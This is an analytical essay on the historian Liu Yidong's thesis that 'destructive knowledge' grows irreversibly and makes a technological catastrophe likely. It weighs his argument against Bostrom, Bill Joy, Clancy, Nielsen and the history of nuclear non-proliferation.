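# Liu Yidong's thesis of destructive knowledge and the risk of human extinction from technology

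## Who Liu Yidong is and what he means by destructive knowledge

Liu Yidong (刘益东, born 1961) is a Chinese historian of science and a research professor at the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. He works on the history and philosophy of science and technology and on science strategy. Since the late 1990s his main subject has been what he calls destructive knowledge (致毁知识, or "ruin-causing knowledge" in his own English abstract), which is roughly scientific knowledge that someone could use to build the means of destroying humanity. He argues that this knowledge accumulates and that nobody can remove it once it exists, so a ruinous catastrophe is certain unless people stop its growth. Philosophers and risk analysts in Britain and the United States have worked on human extinction over the same years, but Liu came to the subject from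 the history of science, and most of his work exists only in Chinese.

### The texts

Liu (2020) gives the fullest account of this work in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major technological risk and the crisis of human security"), where he reviews 22 years of his research and restates its main results. He dates the concept of destructive knowledge to 1999. His bibliography lists only one text from that year, a book chapter called "Is the aim of science the pursuit of truth?", but for the definition he cites a 2000 paper, "The greatest challenge facing humanity and the transformation of science", published in *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* (自然辩证法研究). In 2002 he published a two-part paper in the same journal on the loss of control over the growth of knowledge. He asked whether a society can let scientific knowledge grow while holding back the destructive part of it, and gave 26 reasons for thinking that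 it cannot. In the subtitle of his 2007 book 智业革命 (roughly "The revolution of the knowledge industries"), he concluded that the irreversible growth of destructive knowledge forces a transformation of science, industry and society.

From 2014 Liu's emphasis moved towards economics, with papers on "extensive innovation" (粗放式创新), a phrase modelled on the economists' term for growth that uses up resources without regard to waste. In an April 2015 magazine article, *成也科技败也科技* ("Made by technology, undone by technology"), he explained it to general readers as innovation that mainly seeks economic return and gives no priority to its hazards or the harm it does to others. He compared it to a small-town firm that opens a paper mill in a clean valley, keeps the profit and leaves the pollution to the neighbours. The United States, he wrote, does the same to the whole world. He argued that extensive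 innovation makes destructive knowledge grow and spread, and that this knowledge becomes weapons and other products that end up with terrorists, including those who act alone. Later papers covered the dilemmas that keep societies from correcting large mistakes (2016), technological mega-risk as a field of study (2017) and the failure of research ethics (2018). In 2019 he published a review of 21 years of his own research.

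This account relies on Liu's 2020 summary for the contents of the texts from 1999 to 2007 and the journal papers from 2014 to 2019. An author who restates two decades of his own work tends to make it look more consistent than it was, and any change of mind along the way is hard to see. The 2015 article does at least show that the term was in use five years before the summary, in the same sense and with much the same worries about individuals and small groups.

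*底线思维与科技审度* ("Bottom-line thinking and the reconsideration of science and technology"; Liu 2024), the latest of the main texts, responds to artificial intelligence. Liu takes the sudden advance of AI and the weak response to it as evidence that humanity now lives in a "high-risk society", and he recommends planning for the worst case first.

### The definition

Liu defines destructive knowledge as core knowledge, such as core principles and techniques, that people can use to make products or schemes that lead to ruinous disaster, including weapons of annihilation. His examples are knowledge of nuclear fission and the chain reaction, recombinant DNA technology (joining genetic material from different organisms) and gene editing.

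The definition depends on what people *can* do with the knowledge, so the discoverer's intentions and the record of actual use are irrelevant. "Products or schemes" covers not only weapons but anything with a comparable effect. "Core" narrows the definition by excluding the supporting skill and engineering detail that any real weapon also requires. Liu's examples deliberately combine facts physicists discovered about nature (fission and the chain reaction) with biologists' laboratory techniques (recombinant DNA and gene editing). He holds that discoveries tend to lead to applications, and he concludes that anyone who accepts forbidden zones in technology must accept them in science as well.

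Liu calls knowledge destructive if militaries or malicious people could use it to cause enormous destruction. He says explicitly that he is not separating good knowledge from bad. He does not dispute the value of the new drugs and therapies that gene technology gives medicine, but he counts it as destructive knowledge because a weapon built on it could start a worldwide epidemic.

This is also why he dislikes the usual description of technology as a "double-edged sword". He grants that it is the mainstream view: technology is a neutral tool with good and bad uses, and the remedy is to make its users more responsible. His complaint is that an argument conducted in those terms never ends, because each side can point to its own edge. The complaint seems right, and one can put it more sharply than he does. Every technology has two edges, kitchen knives and antibiotics included, so the metaphor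 cannot pick out any technology for special treatment. A class defined by its worst use can. It allows Liu to pose what he calls the basic question of his research, which is how to stop the growth and spread of one kind of knowledge while the rest continues to grow. (He has not given up the metaphor altogether. One of the dilemmas in his later papers is the "double-edged sword dilemma", his name for the claim that the good edge cannot make up for the bad one.)

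Liu's definition sets no threshold for "ruinous" and offers no test for "core". His biological examples are also very broad. Recombinant DNA technology underlies a large part of modern biology, so if all of it is destructive knowledge, stopping the growth of destructive knowledge means stopping most of molecular genetics. If only the part that bears on making pathogens more dangerous qualifies, the class is much smaller, but somebody has to draw the boundary case by case, which brings back the disputes Liu wanted to escape. The criterion is also easier to apply to past discoveries such as fission, whose consequences are known, than to future ones. Classifying a result that nobody has yet obtained requires forecasting its uses, a difficulty Liu acknowledges. He distinguishes hard from soft destructive knowledge, and a narrow sense of the term from a broad one, which might resolve some of these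 problems, but in 2020 he only names these distinctions and refers readers to the 2007 book for the discussion.

### Mega-risk and ordinary risk

Liu studies destructive knowledge, which contributes to what he calls technological mega-risk (科技巨风险, in later texts 科技重大风险), a risk from science or technology large enough to threaten humanity as a whole. He lists eight features that distinguish mega-risk from ordinary technological risk, and complains that other researchers treat it as the same thing on a larger scale. Some of the eight do little to distinguish the two. Liu himself remarks that mega-risks are well known to be bigger, faster and harder to manage, and his point that people underimate the difficulty of governing them is more about people's judgment than about the risks.

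The most important feature of destructive knowledge is that its benefits do not offset its harms. With the internet, the time people save searching for information can at least partly make up for the time they waste browsing and playing games. But Liu argues that no amount of nuclear power or nuclear medicine can make up for a nuclear war. Subtracting harms from benefits, which is reasonable for ordinary technologies, therefore gives the wrong answer for destructive knowledge.

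Underestimating a mega-risk is also far worse than overestimating it, whereas either mistake about an ordinary risk usually does limited damage. Overestimating a mega-risk at worst delays a technology, while underestimating it brings a disaster and may remove the last chance to correct the error. Liu therefore wants decisions to start from the worst case. He writes that humanity has a long time ahead of it, and a few decades more or less make no difference. This is easier to accept for the species than for the people alive during those decades, some of whom would die because a treatment came late. Liu partly concedes this, since he says that individuals and companies cannot let such opportunities pass.

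Liu also holds that anyone studying mega-risk has to take the viewpoint of humanity, which can reverse the conclusion a government would reach. Nuclear weapons are worth having for a state, because a state without them is open to attack and blackmail, but they make no sense for humanity as a whole. Liu compares them to something inside a person's body that could kill that person dozens of times over. The example shows well how every government can reason correctly from its own position and the world can still end up with thousands of warheads, though it does not show who could act on humanity's behalf.

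Liu says that small and ordinary risks can accumulate or combine into a mega-risk. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the other items on the list because it means that one cannot always tell in advance which kind of risk a technology carries. A policy reserved for mega-risks would miss those that start as ordinary risks.

### His complaint about existential-risk research

Two Western research programmes study nearly the same subject as Liu. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who long directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for threats to human survival. Seth Baum and others work on "global catastrophic risk". Liu praises Bostrom's work on the concept and its classification, and calls it perhaps the longest-running and most influential research to touch on Liu's own subject. But he objects that both programmes group asteroid impacts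 and climate anomalies with dangers from technology. He argues that the two kinds of danger differ in nature, and that treating them as one has kept researchers from studying the technological kind in depth.

This accurately describes the two terms, which group dangers by how bad the outcome would be, whatever the cause. The idea that the causes differ in kind also has some merit. Publishing a paper does not raise the chance that an asteroid strikes the Earth next year, whereas on Liu's view the danger from technology rises with every addition to the stock of destructive knowledge. A method suited to a constant background risk could easily give misleading results for a growing one.

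The further claim, that the grouping has prevented serious work on technology, is much weaker. Bostrom (2018), in *弱势世界假设*, the Chinese version of his "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", examines how technological progress can destabilise civilisation and considers stronger preventive policing and global governance as remedies. Liu's own sources also weaken the claim. He draws the global-catastrophic-risk view from a 2013 law article by Grant Wilson whose title refers to risks from emerging technologies. A 2017 report from Bostrom's group, which Liu criticises at some length, named pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as the most pressing dangers, and human activity causes or worsens all three. Liu's own sorting is also untidy, since he files climate anomalies under nature but elsewhere in the same article blames the industrial market economy for sacrificing the environment.

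Liu also charges that Western researchers keep repeating that such catastrophes are severe but improbable, whereas his own work concludes the opposite. Wilson did write something like this, but the charge is not true of the field as a whole. Liu had reason to know that, because in the 2015 magazine article he reported Bostrom's view that the chance of human extinction this century is at least 20 per cent.

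Liu disagrees with these researchers about causes. He faults the 2017 report because it recommends more international cooperation and better management of global risks but does not address whether the economic system that drives research is itself the problem. Separating asteroids from engineered viruses would not resolve this disagreement.

### Bill Joy's essay of 2000

The closest Western parallel to Liu's thesis is *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay on the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics that Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy (2000) observed that nuclear weapons had, at least for a time, required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would require neither, so small groups or even individuals could use knowledge alone to cause destruction that had once required a state. He called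 this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication added to the danger, because an engineered organism or tiny machine might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", after rejecting two alternatives. He thought escaping into space would abandon most people and might carry the problem along. He also thought defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. Like Liu, he held that ideas cannot be taken back once they are released, and he blamed commercial competition for the pace of technological development.

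The two men seem to have arrived at this independently. Liu dates his concept to the year before, and when Liu discussed Joy in 2015 it was as one of the eminent scientists and technologists, the astronomer Martin Rees among them, who had joined a criticism of technology that used to come mostly from the humanities. (He also credited Joy with a 50 per cent estimate for a civilisation-overturning event within twenty years. The *Wired* essay contains no such estimate. It cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance of coming through.)

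Liu and Joy define dangerous knowledge differently. Fission and the chain reaction come first on Liu's list, while Joy considers nuclear physics the older and more manageable case, because the bomb needs uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge. Joy suggests that cutting the world's arsenals to 100 warheads would remove the nuclear threat of extinction. Liu would not accept this as a lasting solution, because destroying the weapons does not destroy the knowledge of how to make them.

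Joy and Liu also draw opposite conclusions from the same precedent. Joy's best evidence that relinquishment can work is the American decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He thought verification would be difficult but possible, though it would have to be more intrusive than anything tried before and would depend on scientists willing to report their colleagues. Liu points out that the convention permits research for defence, and that a number of countries have continued such work on that basis. Both are right about the facts. The treaty committed states to give up a class of weapons but left much of the knowledge free to grow, and Liu's concern is with the knowledge.

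*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a quick reply to Joy published on Extropy.org in May 2000, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier thinking about future technologies. The charge of being unrealistic applies at least as strongly to Liu, who asks for more. Joy thought the last chance to assert control was fast approaching but had not passed, and he left the outcome open at the end of his essay. Liu's view allowed less room for such hope. By 2002 he was arguing that, under the prevailing model of development, the danger could only grow until disaster came.

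## The argument that growing knowledge makes catastrophe certain

In the 2020 article Liu rests the certainty of disaster on four premises about how knowledge grows and what people do with it.

### The four premises

Two of the premises are that the benefits of a frontier technology cannot make up for its worst harm (non-offsetting) and that the stock of knowledge only grows (irreversible growth).

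His third premise, the chain effect, is that people tend to apply knowledge once they have it. He describes research and development as an institutionalized form of this tendency. He thinks the tendency is strongest for the most destructive knowledge, because a state that doesn't develop a powerful weapon has to fear that a rival will.

The remaining premise is that science reinforces itself without end. New knowledge meets needs but also creates them, and curiosity, the race for priority, commercial pressure and capital keep researchers going until they have tried every possibility. Liu had already made an economic case for this in his 2015 magazine article. He wrote that a computer chip lasts seven or eight years, so many technology companies would fail if customers replaced products only when they wore out. The companies survive by constantly releasing new ones. Organisational and financial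 innovations appear irregularly, he argued, but investment in research reliably produces patents, so a market economy comes to depend on research to stay stable.

Some of these premises are better supported than others. The claim that knowledge grows irreversibly is nearly self-evident for principles that appear in thousands of textbooks. The claim that it will grow without end is a projection from the relatively short history of organised research. The chain effect is only a tendency, so it has exceptions, which matters because the argument is supposed to show that catastrophe is certain.

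### Can knowledge grow selectively?

Liu's basic question is whether knowledge can grow without its destructive part. He answers that it cannot under the model of development that prevails in rich countries, where research and the market economy have merged. He argues that under this model disaster becomes more likely as the danger accumulates, and that catastrophe is certain unless people stop the process in time.

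For this answer he relies on the 26 reasons in his 2002 paper, which the 2020 article mentions but does not list. The article restates one argument from that paper, about forbidden zones in research. Early on, when a ban could still work, nobody knows enough to tell that the research is dangerous. By the time they can tell, the chain effect has made it too late for a ban. A forbidden zone broad enough to be effective is politically unachievable, so only narrow, ineffective ones can be set up.

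The history of nuclear fission partly supports Liu's argument. As Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject. Szilard therefore recognised the danger early, which Liu's argument implies is unlikely. But this did not help much. When he and Albert Einstein later warned President Roosevelt, the American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could.

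Liu also gives six reasons for a related claim, that technological development can increase good effects but can hardly avoid bad ones. Three of them concern ordinary harms: people disagree about what counts as a harm, some harms appear late (his example is DDT), and companies leave known harms in place to save money. These are true but do not show that the destructive part of science is beyond control. The other three matter more for his thesis. He argues that once a discovery is available, someone will try every use it has, that competition forces people to adopt technologies they would rather avoid, and that great destructive power attracts some people because it gives them control over life and death.

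The mathematician John von Neumann reached much the same view in 1955. In a passage quoted by Clancy (2024) in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate, and that attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replies that a few years could be quite valuable if advanced AI is near. Von Neumann did not conclude that disaster was certain. He thought there was no cure for progress, but that people might survive by making a long series of small, correct decisions.

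### The competition-mode trap

Liu thinks nobody stops mainly because of competition, which he considers the leading motive in professional science as well as in business and war. He uses the term "competition-mode trap" (竞争方式陷阱) for a situation in which rivals concentrate on beating each other and overlook the defects in their way of competing, which can then do them more damage than the opponent would. Nuclear war is his clearest case, since a country that starts one may harm itself more than defeat would have. He says the same of biological weapons, because a virus can infect both sides. He adds that even a laboratory that contains the virus cannot keep the knowledge of how to make it from spreading.

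Liu's trap differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In Liu's trap, winning the race is worse than losing it, so a government that understood this would have reason to drop out without waiting for a treaty. But the chain effect depends on nearly the opposite idea, that a state that drops out will suffer for it.

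I think the two ideas are consistent only if we consider probabilities. A state that stays in an arms race avoids falling behind, which is a fairly likely but limited loss, and accepts the risk of a less likely but unlimited one. Whether this is a bad choice depends on how likely the unlimited loss is, which Liu does not estimate.

### What certainty would require

The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. The figures below are illustrative and are not Liu's own. All three cases start from a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year.

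| Hazard rate | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Rises by 2% a year | 27% | 100% |
| Falls by 2% a year | 4.2% | 4.9% |

The increases and decreases are relative, so in the rising case the rate is 0.102 per cent in the second year and reaches 100 per cent after about 350 years. In the falling case the total risk never exceeds about 4.9 per cent.

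If h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazard rates in successive years, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). As long as no single year brings certain disaster, this product shrinks towards zero only if the sum h₁ + h₂ + … grows without limit. Liu could therefore get eventual certainty from a weaker premise than he uses, namely that the danger stays above some fixed level, even if it never rises. But eventual certainty does not by itself make the danger urgent. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster takes almost 700 years to reach 50 per cent. Liu wants to show both certainty and urgency, so he needs a hazard rate that is rising or already high.

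The hazard rate depends on materials, skills, motives and defences as well as knowledge, so it can fall even if knowledge is irreversible and keeps growing. Catastrophe is certain only if the rate does not fall fast enough.

Liu offers some evidence that the danger is rising. He cites a Chinese dissertation that counted about 6,152 technological disasters between 1900 and 2006, 92 per cent of them in roughly the last 30 years. He also cites American figures for releases from biological laboratories, which rose from 16 in 2004 to 128 in 2008 and 269 in 2010. These numbers are a weak guide to the risk of extinction, because more industry and more laboratories produce more accidents, better reporting reveals more of them, and none of these events came close to threatening humanity. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote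 that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more harm. The trend could still exist, since a risk that comes mainly from rare, unprecedented events may leave little trace in accident statistics before a catastrophe occurs.

### Weapons skill can be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi challenged the idea that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argued that building one requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down. If designers stop working and train no successors, that skill dies with them, and a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again.

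Their best evidence is that the physicists of the Manhattan Project badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. As MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 senior physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The staff had to design a special gun, learn to cast plutonium and mould high explosive without cracks, and abandon one bomb design when plutonium from the reactors behaved differently from the first samples.

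Copying was slow too. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, the two men note that the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, partly because it also had to produce the plutonium. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

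This is a good objection to irreversible growth as Liu states it, because part of "the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons" can disappear. It also suggests that letting weapons programmes lapse until their expertise is gone could lower the hazard rate, an option Liu overlooks. Ritchie (2023) develops this idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, institutions and beliefs about the bomb.

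Liu could reply that his definition concerns core principles and techniques, which survive even if tacit skill is lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that textbook physics will not vanish short of a social catastrophe, and they do not rule out that someone taking short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. The Soviet and British cases also partly support Liu, since both countries did get the bomb. Losing tacit skill would delay the danger, probably by years, but would not remove it permanently.

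The objection may also be weaker for biology. Practical skill has been a major barrier to biological weapons, but machines can take over some of the skilled work. Liu pointed out in 2015 that anyone could download the genetic sequence of smallpox or the 1918 influenza virus. Most people could not use the sequence, but a good enough DNA synthesiser would change that. In 2020 he added that Swiss scientists had reconstructed the virus that causes COVID-19 in a laboratory. Their work shows that a sequence and the right tools can now replace a sample of the virus, but because they were experts, it does not show that an amateur could do the same.

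### Defences accumulate too

Knowledge of vaccines, detection methods and safety techniques is just as irreversible as knowledge of how to make a weapon. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024), a scientist at the Astera Institute, asks whether people will ever discover "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He argues that the answer depends on a society's existing protections as well as on the laws of nature. A pathogen that would devastate one population is harmless to another that is already immune. The order of discovery also matters, because a missile is less dangerous to a country that already has an effective shield.

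This answers Liu's argument directly, because good defences could make the hazard rate fall while destructive knowledge keeps growing. There is some evidence that societies respond this way. Clancy notes that American funding for infectious-disease research grew sharply after the AIDS epidemic began and again when officials feared bioterrorism, and that about 5 per cent of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned COVID-19.

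Clancy also uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a good record on short-term predictions) debated long-run risks. He derives an annual chance of a genetically engineered pandemic killing more than 1 per cent of humanity from the biosecurity experts' answers. It rises from 0.18 per cent before 2030 to 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050, then drops to 0.13 per cent for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' figures are much lower and change less. The decline the experts predict after 2050 conflicts with the steady rise Liu expects, although there were only 14 biosecurity experts and nobody knows how much of the decline they attributed to better defences.

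Liu could make the strong reply that defences have to stop every serious threat, since one that gets through is enough for a catastrophe. Nielsen accepts that there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have invented. Self-replicating machines might be an example, in which case the only protection would be not to develop them. If even one such recipe became and stayed available, it could keep the hazard rate above a fixed level and make eventual disaster certain again. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin under existing institutions, and he disagrees with Liu mainly about whether this is inevitable.

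Defensive research can also produce destructive knowledge, as Liu argues about the work that the Biological Weapons Convention permits. I find this less decisive because it shows that defensive research creates some risk, but not that the risk always outweighs the protection.

### Are the benefits worth the risk?

Even if science adds to the danger, it might be worth continuing. Clancy tries to calculate whether this is true of biology by comparing the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. He assumes that scientific progress will eventually bring on a "time of perils", when many more people can engineer deadly viruses, and that the pause would delay its start by a year. The pause would also mean losing a year's gains in income and health.

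A simple version of his model involves a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild, each with a life worth U. Let d be the added annual risk of death during the time of perils. An extra year of that danger threatens the child and therefore the grandchild too, so it costs 2dU. The benefit of a year of science goes to the grandchild. Clancy estimates that it raises the value of a life by about 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.261 per cent through longer life. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives

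d = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 ≈ 0.2%.

If the added risk is below that level, science is worth continuing. His fuller models, which allow for long delays before the world benefits from research, give break-even points of about 0.13 and 0.15 per cent a year. The actual risks he derives from the tournament are well below both, at 0.0021 per cent for the superforecasters and 0.0385 per cent for the experts.

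The result changes when Clancy includes extinction, and it then depends on how much the long-run future is worth. The experts' answers imply an annual extinction risk of about 0.023 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the superforecasters' about 0.00016 per cent. With the experts' figure, a pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, which Clancy leans towards, it would have to be worth more than about 20,000 to 90,000 years.

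Liu would reject Clancy's model, because the non-offsetting premise rules out subtracting harms from benefits when the harm is ruin. But the model helps clarify what that premise commits him to. For ruin short of extinction, the benefits can outweigh the harm on plausible numbers. For extinction, Liu is right if the future is valuable enough, and he does think humanity has a long time ahead of it. If he means that no benefit could justify even a tiny added risk of extinction, then the premise also counts against pauses, since a pause could delay a vaccine or some other defence that humanity turns out to need.

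Liu's objection to the model's scope is stronger. Clancy counts only biological dangers and treats the added risk as constant once the time of perils begins, whereas Liu is concerned with all destructive knowledge and expects the danger to keep growing. A larger or rising hazard rate could reverse Clancy's result, but to show that it does, Liu would need numbers that his four premises do not provide.

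### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper is the closest academic counterpart to Liu's argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent," and Liu likewise argues that the growth of knowledge is irreversible.

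Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method, and banning the materials would require extreme surveillance. Making the bomb would take almost no tacit skill, so the delay that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe would disappear. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that real nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

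His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from carrying out dangerous acts, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, a threshold well below extinction.

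Bostrom has to assume that the urn contains a black ball. He considers this an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Liu thinks the danger builds up across many discoveries, so he does not need any single one to be so dangerous. But he has to assume three things that Bostrom does not need: that the total danger keeps rising as knowledge grows, that competition will push people to apply the most dangerous knowledge, and that benefits cannot make up for ruin.

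Bostrom also allows that a protective technology or a large enough change in the world's institutions could close a vulnerability again, and he says explicitly that the hypothesis does not imply doom. Liu's conclusion is conditional too, since he thinks a different model of development could avert disaster. But he wants to stop dangerous knowledge from growing, whereas Bostrom would let it grow if governments could stop people from misusing it. If a black ball is both easy to use and impossible to defend against, Bostrom's approach requires almost perfect surveillance for as long as the knowledge exists. Liu's approach avoids the need for this surveillance only if people can recognise dangerous research before doing it, and he argues in his discussion of forbidden zones that they usually cannot.

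## Why Liu thinks existing safeguards fail, and how AI tests the claim

Liu (2020) thinks laws, treaties and careful scientists cannot keep people from using the growing stock of dangerous knowledge, and he lists ten gaps in humanity's defences. Four are general: it is hard to get technology's good effects without its bad ones, people cannot choose which knowledge grows, research follows a market-driven Western model, and scholarship on the subject is weak. The other six concern particular safeguards, namely research ethics and law, the conscience of scientists, deterrence, inspection, timely prevention and the correction of mistakes. Liu admits that the ten overlap and that he has left some out.

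### Ethics, law and conscience

Liu argues that ethics and law cannot reach every laboratory. In ordinary life a rule works well enough if most people follow it, because the few who break it do limited harm. In science, he says, making a discovery once has the same effect as making it a hundred times, because the result spreads online. He counts 233 countries and regions with different rules, and lists the high seas, desert islands and hackers as further gaps.

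His example is a "three-parent" baby born in 2016, after doctors moved the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg. Liu writes that an American team carried out the procedure in Mexico because the United States prohibited it and Mexico did not. (He mistakenly calls it gene editing, but moving a nucleus does not rewrite any gene.) The example shows that a determined team can escape a national ban by crossing a border. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the procedure affected one family, and a ban that some people evade can still slow the work by depriving it of money and staff.

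Wang Yanyu (2020), a colleague at Liu's institute, gives a better example in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on the risks of artificial intelligence"). In July 2018, about 2,400 researchers from more than 90 countries signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at United Nations talks in Geneva, the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons, and the talks ended with non-binding recommendations. Wang also reports that Google decided to leave Project Maven, an American military AI programme, after its staff protested, but Amazon kept promoting its image recognition to the Pentagon.

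Liu is just as doubtful about making scientists more responsible. A few irresponsible people would be enough to cause a disaster, and people disagree about what responsibility requires. Einstein urged the American government to develop the bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, so the Manhattan Project counted as responsible at the time. Liu thinks nothing could have been less responsible from humanity's viewpoint. Otto Hahn, who helped discover nuclear fission, is a harder case for anyone who relies on conscience, because he wasn't trying to develop a weapon. Liu cites Hahn's Nobel Prize as proof that he acted responsibly, which is a poor argument because the prize rewards the importance of a discovery. But no code of research ethics would have stopped Hahn's experiment.

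### Deterrence and non-proliferation

States that build advanced weapons often rely on mutual deterrence, in which nobody attacks because the victim could destroy the attacker in return. Liu attributes the absence of nuclear war since 1945 to luck, pointing to crises and accidents that nearly led to war. He thinks people wrongly credit deterrence, and then expect it to work for genetic, AI and nanotechnology weapons too. He adds that these newer weapons do not need scarce materials, so they will not stay in the hands of states. Terrorists and lone individuals may have nothing that a government can threaten, and deterrence cannot prevent a virus from leaking from a laboratory by accident.

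The near misses show that deterrence is fragile, but they don't show that it was useless. Liu's point about cheap weapons is stronger, and the history of nuclear non-proliferation helps show why. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, fewer than a dozen have them, and South Africa has dismantled its arsenal. Liu leaves this out of his list. Treaties, inspections, export controls and alliances all helped, without requiring anyone to give up knowledge of nuclear physics. They failed to stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, but a safeguard that sometimes fails can still lower the yearly probability of catastrophe.

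Non-proliferation is good evidence against the claim that safeguards fail in general. However, nuclear inspectors have uranium and plutonium to count, so it is much weaker evidence that safeguards would work for a weapon made from common materials.

### Inspection and timing

Liu also argues that less capable people cannot detect dangers that more capable people create, on purpose or by accident. He calls this the "law of high-level blinding" (高位蒙蔽定律) and compares it to doping in sport, where chemists try to stay ahead of the tests. He adds that one party can create a danger alone, but controlling it requires many parties to agree.

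Doping is a more mixed example than Liu suggests. Testing laboratories store samples for years and have caught many athletes by retesting them with better methods. Inspectors can also use informants and purchase records, which don't require them to be as clever as the people they inspect. But catching a cheat eight years later still gives the sport some protection, while discovering an engineered virus after it has spread is too late.

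The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, also concerns timing. Early in a technology's life nobody can predict its effects well, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. Liu extended this first to research bans, which he thinks come too early to be justified or too late to work, and then to safeguards in general. People's understanding of a gap usually moves from a vague worry to a clear statement, then to a dispute, and finally to agreement. They aren't alarmed by a gap that opens slowly, and they have no time to respond to one that opens suddenly. By the time people agree, other things depend on whatever caused the gap, so repairing it can be harder than starting again.

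Liang Zheng, a specialist in AI governance at Tsinghua University, gave a more hopeful account to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2023). He said that societies had repeatedly escaped the Collingridge dilemma by adapting. Manufacturers fitted cars with brakes before selling them in large numbers, and were still adding protection such as airbags more than a century after the car was invented. Liang conceded that AI was moving much faster. Each car crash also killed only a few people, and engineers could learn from it. This kind of adaptation works only if a society can survive its errors, and Liu thinks errors with frontier technologies will not be survivable.

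Liu therefore wants governance researchers to take deadlines seriously. Constructive technology assessment, for example, brings social scientists into the design of a technology from the start. He considers it better than the alternatives, but says it can prevent a mega-risk only if it covers every dangerous technology in time, and there are too few trained people for that.

### Why large errors persist

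The gap Liu considers most serious is the failure to correct large errors. He explains it with four dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma, from which Liu takes the lesson that people can suffer from a mistake without learning to avoid it.
- The moving-train dilemma (动车困境). People usually discover an error while the activity is under way, and they go on with it while they argue about how to fix it, because they cannot stop first and correct later.
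- The double-edged sword dilemma, which is the non-offsetting premise under another name.
- The magic-ring dilemma (魔戒困境). Technology gives great power to people of no special importance, and eventually to robots, so it takes less and less to make a large error. Some people will be unable to resist using the power.

Liu argues that people can correct a large error only if four conditions hold at the same time: they understand the error correctly and agree about it, they expect to gain from acting together, they can take effective joint action, and "other relevant conditions" are met. He says that environmental policy has met the first condition but not the second, and that technological risk had not met even the first. As evidence about the environment, he says that the United States did not sign the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. It signed in 1998 but never ratified the treaty, which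 supports his point about equally well.

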